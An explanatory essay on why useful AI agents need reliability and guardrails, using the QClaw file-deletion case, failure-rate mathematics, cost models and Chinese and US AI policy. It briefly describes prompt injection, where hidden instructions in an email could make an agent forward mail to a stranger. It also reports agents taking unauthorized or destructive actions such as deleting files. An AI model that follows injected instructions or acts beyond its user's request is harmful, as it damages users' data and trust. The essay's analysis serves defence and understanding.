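# Why economically useful AI agents need reliability and guardrails, and how that differs from a race toward general intelligence

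## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a payment account, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks as well as answer questions. Because an agent acts, its mistakes can do damage before anyone has read its output. Some analysts and officials therefore argue, on economic grounds, that companies building AI for everyday use have to make it stable and controllable and put guardrails around it, whereas a race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) rewards the highest capability.

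In March 2026 a consultant in Shanghai, surnamed Luo, told The Wire China that he had tried QClaw, an agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. QClaw packages OpenClaw, an open-source agent that was then spreading fast in China, so that people can give it instructions through the messaging app WeChat. Luo told QClaw to organize his files into two folders. It permanently erased dozens of documents, including reports he had written for clients, and he said he would not let AI touch his work computer again.

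Luo had asked for something ordinary. Tencent opened QClaw to the general public on 20 March and promised installation in 20 seconds, according to CnTechPost's *Tencent opens QClaw to public testing amid fierce AI rivalry* (2026). A promotional post from early April, Tencent's *QClaw for File Organization* (2026), advertises this very use. In its sample run a user asks QClaw to clean up a Downloads folder of 87 items. QClaw sorts 80 of them by type and moves the other seven, all more than 90 days old, to the Trash without asking. Another sample sets up a weekly routine that empties older items from the Trash. Run both, and an old file that nobody asked QClaw to delete is gone for good some weeks later. (None of this explains Luo's loss. The Wire China did not report which step went wrong.)

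### How a wrong word becomes a wrong action

A chatbot given Luo's request would have replied with text, perhaps a list of which file belongs where. The model inside an agent also produces only text, but the software around it executes some of that text as commands. *Agent Harness Engineering*, a guide for programmers, describes a cycle in which the model reasons, acts through a tool call, observes the result and repeats. To sort files, the model reads the instruction and a list of the files, plans two folders, and issues a command to move a file. It then reads the computer's response, which is also text, before choosing the next step. In a long task, this cycle can repeat dozens of times with nobody watching.

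Tiezhen Wang heads Asia-Pacific ecosystem work at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wang told The Wire China that a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so there is always a small chance that it picks a wrong one. An agent that runs in the background while its owner sleeps, Wang said, "will turn these wrong words into action."

Here is one way that can happen, though not necessarily what happened in Luo's case. On a Mac, the command that moves a file can also rename it. Suppose the model plans to move reports into a folder called "Clients" but leaves out the command that creates it. Because the folder doesn't exist, the first move renames the first report "Clients". The second move gives the second report the same name and overwrites the first. Forty moves later, only one report is left, and no error has appeared. A model that listed the folder's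 contents after the first move could have caught the problem, which is why the observing step matters so much. In a chatbot's answer, the missing command would have done no harm until somebody acted on the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, makes the general point that agent failures can cause greater harm because people have fewer chances to intervene.

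### The software around the model

Engineers call the software around the model a harness. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), the term covers the loop, the tools, the guardrails and the handling of what the model gets to read. The same model can be a chatbot in one harness and an agent with a credit card in another. The harness can also affect how the model behaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites findings that models often comply with harmful requests more readily as agents than as chatbots.

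A skill is an add-on set of instructions, often written by a stranger, that tells an agent how to do a particular task. In Anthropic's design, the model starts with a short description of each skill and opens the full text only when a task requires it.

Permissions determine what an agent may do, such as running code or spending money. A permission prompt asks a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and accounts the agent can reach. Tencent's second agent, WorkBuddy, has tighter limits of this kind. Ding Ning, Tencent Cloud's head of developer AI products, says in Cheng's *Tencent gets bolder with agentic AI as OpenClaw sparks hype and competition* that WorkBuddy works only inside folders the user has designated.

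A folder limit keeps mistakes from spreading outside the folder but doesn't prevent mistakes inside it. If Luo's reports were among the files he wanted sorted, the limit would not have saved them. A backup would have, and a prompt before each deletion might have. Anthropic suggests using reversibility to decide where to put such prompts. With a general command-line tool, the harness receives a string of text that has the same form whether the command is harmless or destructive. If developers give a hard-to-reverse action its own tool, the harness can recognize the action and hold it until the user confirms.

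All of these measures are guardrails. A guardrail is any limit, inside or outside the model, that prevents, stops or contains a harmful action. Training a model to ask before it deletes something also counts. Many guardrails serve a broader property called controllability, which is the ability of users or operators to limit, interrupt, correct and undo what an agent does.

Agents also have to cope with attackers. A model receives its user's instructions and the material it reads, such as web pages and emails, as text in the same conversation. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in that material and the model follows them as if they came from its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the technique to phishing, the fake emails that trick people into giving up passwords. If a user asks for a summary of the morning's email, hidden instructions in one message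 could make the agent forward the email to a stranger.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an earlier OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes failures, where the agent does its job badly or harmfully, from vulnerabilities, which let an attacker take it over, and from abuse, where someone uses an agent to do harm. The economic argument applies most directly to failures and vulnerabilities, because those often hurt the buyer. Abuse mostly hurts other people, so a buyer has less reason to pay for protection against it.

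### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the system performs, whether it holds up when conditions change, and how limited the harm is when it fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take this view of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They point out that two agents can have the same average success rate even if one fails predictably on specific tasks and the other fails at random.

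Two hypothetical agents each file 1,000 invoices a month and get 900 right. Agent A never fails on typed invoices and always fails on handwritten ones, which make up a tenth of the total. Agent B fails on one invoice in ten, with no pattern. A firm that uses Agent A can give the 100 handwritten invoices to a clerk and leave the rest unchecked. A firm that uses Agent B doesn't know which 100 are wrong, so it has to accept the errors or check all 1,000 invoices, which may take nearly as long as filing them without the agent.

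Repeated attempts widen the difference between the two. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. If each agent tries every invoice ten times, and Agent B's failures are independent of one another, pass@10 is 90% for Agent A and almost exactly 100% for Agent B, so Agent B looks better on that measure. But pass^10 is still 90% for Agent A and only about 35% for Agent B.

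Both measures ignore severity. A misfiled invoice and a permanently deleted one each count as one failure, though only the second would have upset Luo. Rabanser and colleagues define reliability as independent of capability, so a very capable agent can be unreliable and a less capable one can be highly reliable within a narrow range of work. Finding out whether the two rise together in practice requires measurement.

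### The argument in five premises

Stated in these terms, the argument has five parts, and it's possible to accept some and reject others.

1. Useful agents act with real authority over files, accounts or money.
2. Their value depends on how often they fail and what the failures cost.
3. Buyers therefore pay for reliability and control.
4. Developers who build AI for use will therefore supply reliability and control.
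5. A race toward general intelligence rewards something else.

Surveys and usage records can show how much authority agents need. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing, told The Wire China that the features that make OpenClaw so functional also make it potentially dangerous, since users have to give it broad access to their computers before it can work. Many agents work with less access. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combines a survey with interviews of teams that run agents, describes some agents that have read-only access and write bug reports for an engineer to review. Others can make changes, but the changes must first pass rule-based checks in a sandbox.

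The premise about value is largely arithmetic, with incident reports to supply the costs. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the policy research organization RAND, applies it to firms and whole nations: what counts is the net benefit of AI, after subtracting the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. Marc Brooker of Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes the case for single products. In *It’s time to be right* (2026), Brooker sorts agents by how often they fail and how seriously:

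| | Serious failures | Minor failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | Almost nobody uses the agent | People use it where sloppy work is acceptable, such as summarizing an email about a soccer league |
| **Rare** | Mostly experts, who can review and debug the output | Everybody can use it |

Brooker's hypothesis is that defects will limit the market for agents more than capability will. (AWS sells tools for constraining agents, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.)

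Buyers' complaints are easier to establish than what they pay for. The teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* reported reliability as their main bottleneck, but that is a stated concern, and Luo, who swore off locally installed tools, is only one user. Stronger evidence would be a firm that chose a slower or more expensive agent because it failed less often. Buyers also have to recognize a reliable agent before they can pay extra for one. At an event on 6 March where Tencent staff helped more than 500 people install OpenClaw, about 80% of the participants had no technical background, according to a Tencent manager quoted by Cheng.

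Even if buyers want reliability, developers may not deliver it. The evidence on this comes from what companies build, what their engineers report about it, and the legal and insurance rules that decide who bears a loss. Tencent's record so far can be interpreted in more than one way. When it launched QClaw abroad in April, Tencent (2026) announced a security module to detect malicious instructions and poisoned skills. A month earlier, Ding had acknowledged that excitement over OpenClaw had accelerated WorkBuddy's release.

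There are also general reasons to doubt that supply follows demand. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes that common product metrics, such as task completion rate, penalize an agent for stopping to ask questions, even when the questions are warranted. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that agents in a competitive marketplace may have an incentive to skip expensive safety checks to win on price or speed.

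It may be unclear who should supply the reliability and guardrails. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan when its user wants ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company that deployed the agent could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have declined to let it buy anything. Each can blame the others, which weakens everyone's reason to spend money on prevention.

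The contrast with a race toward general intelligence rests partly on stated strategies. In a 2025 opinion piece for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke describe AGI as the theoretical point at which AI matches or outperforms people on most cognitive tasks. They argue that the race to reach it is between American companies, while China's government aims for adoption across the economy. Jackson contrasts a sprint to advanced AI with the marathon of putting it to use, in which the damage from accidents slows competitors down. Policy documents and company statements can show which goal a government or firm says it is pursuing, but a company can pursue both. OpenAI's chief executive predicts AGI within a few years, and OpenAI also sells agents.

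If more capable models are also more reliable, then the race toward general intelligence produces reliability as a by-product, and the contrast between the two is much weaker. An Anthropic article gives a small example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end long tasks too early as it approached the limit of how much text it could handle at once, so engineers built resets into the harness to compensate. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't have this problem, so the resets became unnecessary. The article still recommends user confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

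## Theory: how failure rates and costs decide whether an agent is worth using

Suppose a job takes an agent n steps, each step goes right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the job. If the steps are independent, the job succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 100-step job only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. To finish 99 out of 100 such jobs, it must get no more than about one step in 10,000 wrong.

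A short demonstration hides how much small differences in reliability matter over a long task. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a ten-step task without a mistake nine times out of ten, and a spectator would struggle to tell it from an agent that gets 99.9% right. Over 100 steps, the 99% agent usually makes at least one mistake, while the 99.9% agent usually makes none.

### When the steps are not independent

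Real agents break the assumptions behind p^n, and the breaks push the answer both up and down.

An agent can make a wrong step and still finish the job if it repairs the mistake in time. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes before they do any harm, only one step in 1,000 goes wrong for good. Its success rate on the 100-step job then rises from 37% to 90%, the same gain as cutting its error rate tenfold. Whether a mistake can be repaired depends on the agent's environment as well as on the model. In the earlier example of the missing "Clients" folder, an agent could have repaired the mistake after the first move, but after the second it would have needed a backup.

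One mistake can also cause others. An agent that misreads its instructions at step 3 of 100 may carry the misreading through the remaining 97 steps. The chance of error then rises along the way, and p^n overestimates the agent's chance of success.

Then there is the question of what happens when several agents work together. A firm might have a second agent review the work of the first. If each misses one error in ten, and their misses have nothing to do with each other, only one error in 100 gets past both. If both run on the same model they may miss the same errors, and in the worst case the reviewer adds nothing. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model show a strong tendency to fail together, and warn against simply multiplying the reliabilities of the parts. (Shared failures aren't always bad news.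 In a chain where every step has to succeed, failures that bunch up in a few jobs leave more of the other jobs untouched.)

Sometimes no single part has failed. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Pan and colleagues also cite experiments with hierarchies of agents in which longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorized actions even as the agents completed more of their tasks, so a firm that tracked only completed tasks would have seen an improvement.

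### Ord's half-life

Steps are awkward to count, since one command may rename a file and another may rebuild a database. The philosopher Toby Ord measures tasks by human working time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call such a chance a hazard rate, and a constant one produces the same curve as radioactive decay:

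S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and T50 is the agent's time horizon at 50% success, which serves as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is how Ord explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice.

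The longest horizon that the research organization METR reported for public models in November 2026 was 27 hours. Ord's formula implies that an agent with that horizon reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to about 8.7 hours, and 99% on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. Each additional nine in the success rate divides the task length by ten, so the agent would reach 99.9% only on tasks of up to a little over two minutes.

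The evidence for the model came from METR's data on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. Ord fitted his curve more by eye and argument than by formal testing, and found that it matched the results about as well overall as METR's curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them is about 0.25, while a constant hazard implies 0.32, but Ord considers the difference within the noise. The model also explains why METR found almost identical doubling times for the two horizons, since halving the hazard doubles every horizon.

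This has an awkward consequence for the contrast between useful agents and a race for capability. If a single number governs an agent's performance at every success rate, a developer that cares only about T50 lengthens the 99% horizon by the same factor without trying to. Reliability comes free, but late. Under a constant hazard the 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon, which is six doublings behind. Ord translated that into about four years, at the seven-month doubling time that METR found in early 2025. (At the 3.6 months METR reported in November 2026, it would be less than two.)

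Ord cautioned that METR's tasks may be unlike ordinary work, because they can all be scored automatically, involve no other agents, and have lax resource limits. People also don't fit the curve well. The human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would predict a success rate near 6% at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%. People may be better at fixing earlier mistakes, or the data may mix people of different ability.

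### What happened to the constant hazard

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the half-life model's constant hazard rate and accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that uses the Weibull curve, a common tool for studying how machines wear out. The curve is S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k), where S(t) is the chance that an agent has not failed by time t, and T50 is the time at which that chance is 50%. When k is 1, the curve is the same as the half-life model. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the early stretch becomes less likely to fail in the next minute. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for humans was about 0.37.

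For a given half-life, a lower k means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones. Here is what each curve implies for an agent with a 27-hour horizon, on the assumption that k = 0.6 still holds for models this capable:

| Success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 54 hours | 86 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
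| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

The two curves differ by a factor of about 17 in the bottom row, which matters most to someone who wants to give an agent control of a bank account. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems right because there are too few failures on short tasks to show which curve is right there.

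As models improved, k hardly changed. Nearly all the progress came from a general fall in the hazard, so the Weibull curve still has the awkward consequence described above, that all the horizons lengthen together.

Whether an agent really becomes safer as it works is another matter. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves can't establish it, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Imagine two kinds of task in equal numbers. The agent has a half-life of 100 hours on the easy kind and one hour on the hard kind, and both hazards are perfectly constant. Average success on one-hour tasks is about 75%. Someone who assumed a single constant hazard would extrapolate from this to 10% on eight-hour tasks, but the true average is 47%, because the agent still completes nearly all the easy ones. Plot only the averages, and the hazard appears to fall with time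 although it never does. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.)

Repeated runs of the same task help show whether failures depend on the task or occur at random. Zhao found no evidence in METR's repeated runs that hazards decline within tasks. For the five models with the longest horizons in METR's earlier data release, the results count against a flat or falling hazard. These results depend on assumptions that the data can't verify, and in the later release they vary with how METR obtained its human times. A rising estimate might mean that errors compound, or only that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent.

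Zhao cites a result that may be more useful to a buyer than the whole dispute. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, either all successes or all failures, while independent runs would have produced about 60%. So agents tend to fail on particular tasks, which makes them somewhat more like the invoice agent that always fails on handwriting than the one that fails at random, though the tasks to avoid may be harder to recognize than handwriting.

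### What one task is worth

A success rate can't settle whether an agent is worth using until someone attaches money to it. The simplest version needs three amounts: the benefit B of a success, the loss L from a failure, and the running cost c, which the user pays either way. The expected value of handing over one task is

pB − (1 − p)L − c

Suppose an agent pays a firm's suppliers. Each correct payment saves $20 of staff time (B), each wrong one costs an average of $500 to sort out (L), and the agent costs $1 per task to run (c). The firm breaks even when the agent's success rate, p, equals (L + c)/(B + L), which is 501/520, or about 96.35%. At 95%, which would be a very good score on many benchmarks, the firm loses an average of $7 per task by using the agent, because the expected benefit is $19 while the expected loss is $25 and the running cost is $1.

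The firm could add a check that costs $3 per task and catches 90% of the failures before the money leaves. If a caught failure brings no benefit but does no damage, expected losses fall from $25 to $2.50, and the firm gains $12.50 on each task instead of losing $7. To earn that much without the check, the agent would have to be right 98.75% of the time, which means failing a quarter as often. The check also lowers the break-even success rate to about 77%.

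The price of the check matters as much as its quality. If catching the same failures takes $20 of a clerk's time, the firm loses $4.50 on each task, slightly less than it would lose with no check. The $3 check costs more than it saves once the agent fails on fewer than about one payment in 150. A check is worth less than calculated here if it also rejects good payments.

Reversibility lowers L, the loss from a failure. If the firm can recall a wrong payment for $10, the agent with a 95% success rate earns $17.50 per task without any check, and it would be worth using even at a success rate of 37%. Moving files to the Trash instead of erasing them also lowers L. But somebody has to notice the mistake while it is still reversible, and if the Trash is emptied weekly, as Tencent advertises, they have at most a week. If one wrong payment in ten goes unnoticed until the full $500 is lost, the average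 loss rises to $59 and the gain falls to about $15 per task, which is still more than the agent earns with the $3 check.

An agent can do some of this work itself by stopping and handing the matter to a person when it detects that its reasoning is unsupported. Pan and colleagues would count this as reliable behavior. If the payment agent did this at no extra cost in nine out of ten cases where it would otherwise have failed, the firm would earn $15.50 per task.

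The formula uses the average loss per failure, which hides how much losses vary. An average of $500 could mean that every failure costs $500, or that one failure in 100 costs $50,000 and the others cost nothing. In the second case, a firm that makes 10,000 payments a year with a 95% success rate would have about five $50,000 losses, which a bank could absorb but a small importer might not. L also includes only the user's losses, so it omits harm to anyone else unless law or insurance makes the user pay for it. And p applies only to a particular combination of model, prompt, tools and permissions, so Pan and colleagues recommend new tests whenever any of these changes.

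Combining the formula with Ord's curve gives a rough estimate of how long a task this firm should delegate. It is rough because it holds the dollar amounts fixed, though longer tasks are usually worth more. An agent with a 27-hour half-life meets the 96.35% threshold on tasks of up to about an hour and a half. With the $3 check, the limit rises to about ten hours. On the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the limits are about 12 minutes without the check and five hours with it. The check is therefore worth more when nobody knows which curve is right, because it lowers the success rate the firm needs, and the two curves disagree most, in relative terms, at high success rates.

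### One success, or success every time

The gap between pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (the chance that all k succeed) grows quickly with k, even for a good agent. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, pass@8 is nearly 100%, since all eight attempts would fail only once in 100 million times. Pass^8 is 43%, so a customer who asks the agent to do the same job every day for eight days will more likely than not see it fail at least once.

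Compounding can also raise an agent's chance of success. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each of 100 steps fails about 63% of the time, while an agent with a 1% chance of success on each of 100 attempts at a problem solves it about 63% of the time. Whether either agent is worth using depends on what the user needs, not just on how often it succeeds at a single step or attempt.

Somebody still has to identify the successful attempt. A user who picks at random from eight answers of unknown quality gets a right answer 90% of the time, the same as with one answer. A high pass@k is valuable only if the answers can be checked, and only if checking costs no more than the answer is worth.

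If an agent tends to succeed or fail on the same tasks every time, retrying helps less than it would if runs were independent, and requiring every run to succeed lowers the success rate less. This narrows the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of METR's data, in which the 50% horizon for four successes out of four was, on average, 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for a single run. Under Ord's original model, with independent runs, it would be four times shorter.

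When failed attempts do no damage and checking is free, an agent can be worth using even at very low success rates. *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines Ord's half-life with running costs and finds that an agent's cost per success grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's grows in proportion to it. In a simple version, an agent that costs one hundredth as much per hour as a person stays cheaper up to about 6.6 half-lives, where it succeeds 1% of the time. Halving the agent's price adds only one more half-life, so longer half-lives matter more than cheaper computing in the post's analysis.

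### Mathematics as the favorable case

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 preprints on 372 open problems in mathematics, all by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, with special cases solved in another 27%, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026).

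The model made publishable progress on about 9% of the problems. A payment agent with that success rate would be a disaster, but here the roughly 3,600 failures only used some of OpenAI's computing time, and the successes included progress on some of the best-known open problems in the field.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues convert, with strong caveats, to $100 to $1,000. If each unsuccessful problem cost as much as a successful one (OpenAI hasn't said), the total cost per problem with progress, including failures, would be about $1,100 to $11,000. With L near zero, the task-value formula requires only that pB exceed c. Many universities would pay more than $11,000 for progress on a major open problem.

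L isn't quite zero, as the errors that got through show. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the two others depended on. A mistake in a chain of an agent's actions would spread in the same way. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. The damage was limited because withdrawing a preprint is easy and nobody had yet built much on these three. It would have been greater if the error had surfaced after ten years of further work.

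A computer did much of the checking. OpenAI released many of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean version. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by a mathematician who works with Lean, estimates that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code and explains what a reader has to do before relying on that code.

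The reader must first confirm that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this at once. But stating the Hodge conjecture currently takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Lean's standard library. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI never said that it did). For example, in a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, the main theorem in the code matches a corollary in the paper.

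Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, and the blogger's own computer ran out of memory checking them. The check finished only after Anthropic lent the blogger a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The blogger had first put the code in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all of a user's files.

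### Where the line falls

The payment agent and the mathematics model differ in how hard it is to find a mistake and how much harm a missed mistake does. This distinction only partly matches the one between useful agents and general intelligence.

Much commercial work is like mathematics in this respect. An agent that writes code in a sandbox can fail repeatedly and still be useful if good automatic tests reject the bad versions. An agent with read-only access that drafts bug reports can be wrong fairly often if an engineer can dismiss a bad report in a minute. Buyers of such agents may reasonably prefer a more capable model that fails more often. The case for reliability and guardrails is much stronger for agents that send money, delete records or write to customers, where an error may do serious damage before anyone notices it, and for work that takes as long to check as to do.

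Research toward general intelligence also includes work that is hard to check. A proof can be checked without an experiment, but confirming which of two training methods works better may require a second expensive experiment, and an agent that gets the answer wrong can mislead other researchers or agents for weeks. A company that cares only about general intelligence could therefore still want reliable agents for its own laboratory, while a company that sells only everyday tools could manage with unreliable agents if its customers' tests catch the mistakes.

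## Policy documents and company statements: building for use or for general intelligence

How much a developer cares about reliability depends partly on what it is trying to build, and governments and companies have put many of their aims in writing. The most explicit official plan to build AI for use is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), from China's cabinet, the State Council. In the plan, AI+ for short, the State Council tells every ministry and province to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, public administration and international cooperation.

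### Seventy percent of what?

The plan's best-known target is a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 for "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" together. The State Council's own list of smart devices includes connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. The official wording doesn't specify whether the 70% refers to people, households or firms. The Wire China presented that figure more narrowly, as a target for the share of enterprises that have put agents into their workflows.

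Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, read the target differently, taking it to mean that over 70% of people in China would use these technologies daily. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, noted that Beijing had given no guidance on how to measure penetration. In May 2026 an official repeated the 70% figure in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), again without saying what it was a percentage of.

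Whether China meets the 70% target could depend on whether it counts people or firms. In a city where 75% of adults own a phone with an AI assistant and 10% of firms run an agent, the target is already met if adults are counted, but 60 points away if firms are counted.

Local governments have raised the number anyway. The Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), its action plan for AI+, sets targets of more than 70% in 2026, a year early, and more than 80% in 2027. Neither target, as worded, requires the devices or agents to work well. Luo's copy of QClaw, the agent that erased his client reports, could have counted toward the total for as long as he kept it installed. A target like this rewards officials for getting agents into use, so the incentive to make the agents good has to come from somewhere else.

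### Controllable by whom?

Chinese officials do ask for good agents, and they use similar wording from document to document. Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. Premier Li Qiang's action plan for global AI governance, announced that July, calls for "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness", as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke pointed out in The Wire China. AI+ uses the full phrase only in its passage on global governance, though its overall requirements include "security and controllability".

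In May 2026, three agencies applied similar language to products in China's first policy for agents. According to the translation published with Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the policy makes safety, reliability and trustworthiness baseline requirements from research to sale.

These words have broader meanings than an English reader might expect. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety from accidents and security against deliberate harm, according to a translators' note to AI+. "Controllable" can refer to three kinds of control. A user may want to stop an agent before it sends money. The state may want agents to respect what the May policy calls mainstream societal values. Geopolitechs also describes a strong emphasis on "indigenous controllability", which means running agents on domestic chips and operating systems so that no foreign supplier can cut them off.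 The economic argument involves only the user's control, which the May policy provides for by giving users the final say over what an agent does on its own. But a Chinese official who praises controllable AI may mean any of the three.

This language is also weak support for the argument that commercial pressure will make developers supply reliability and control, because an official who was confident of that would have less reason to require them. The documents show that Beijing wants both widespread use and safe agents, and that it doesn't trust the market alone to make agents safe.

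### The mass route

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told The Wire China that "China's core strategy is diffusion of AI models and applications", with a very proactive stance on putting agents into sectors from finance to manufacturing. Diffusion here means the spread of a technology through an economy. Official statistics fit the description: China's daily use of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, rose from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 to 140 trillion in March 2026. (Token counts measure activity. An agent stuck in a loop all night adds to them handsomely.)

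China Policy's *AI follows a 'mass route' with stronger application potential* summarizes the views of Zheng Yongnian, who heads the public policy school at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. He contrasts China's "mass route" of cheaper models fitted to particular industries with an American "elite route" toward AGI and frontier models that are often closed and expensive.

Zheng calls the two complementary, though, and grants the United States the advantage in general-purpose models. He bases his case for the mass route on cost, China's manufacturing base and the supply of data, and hardly mentions reliability. The risks he raises are leaks of sensitive data and the influence of AI-driven content on young people, not agent errors such as paying the wrong supplier. Tse and Zheng both support the claim that China is building for use, but neither argues that this makes agents dependable.

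### What the American labs say they want

OpenAI's mission, as set out in its 2018 charter, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Anthropic describes its mission as ensuring that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. Google DeepMind's stated mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, and its founders have named general intelligence as the goal since starting the company in 2010.

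OpenAI defines AGI in terms of useful work, even though these statements seem at first to put all three on the elite route. According to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a news report that Fidelity carried, OpenAI's definition is autonomous systems that surpass people at most economically valuable tasks. A system that paid the wrong supplier one time in 20 wouldn't surpass a competent clerk at accounts payable, however good it was at mathematics. Taken literally, OpenAI's definition would be met only after agents had become reliable enough to employ.

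The "most" tasks in the definition needn't include the ones where errors do the greatest damage, and a company can impress investors with a model's best results long before the model is fit to run a payroll. The mission statements don't settle whether a company will work first on improving those best results or on making the model reliable.

Policy documents and company statements are also written for an audience. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke observe that American companies have cited the prospect of losing an AGI race to China when asking the US government for energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, telling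 the new president that America must win the AI war.

The American government has been vaguer about what it is racing toward. The White House called its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and proposed removing barriers to innovation (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). But the plan does not explicitly mention AGI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found the Trump administration more skeptical of AGI than its predecessor and more concerned with keeping American technology dominant worldwide. "Racing to AGI" describes the companies and some members of Congress better than it describes federal policy.

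### The critics of the race

Several American critics think the race has pulled policy in the wrong direction. Alvin Graylin makes a recent and detailed case in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. He disputes the belief that the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. He argues that no level of AI capability confers omnipotence, and that rivals will copy whatever the leader builds, much as the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He estimates that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. If good models are cheap and plentiful, he argues, the advantage goes to whoever uses them most effectively.

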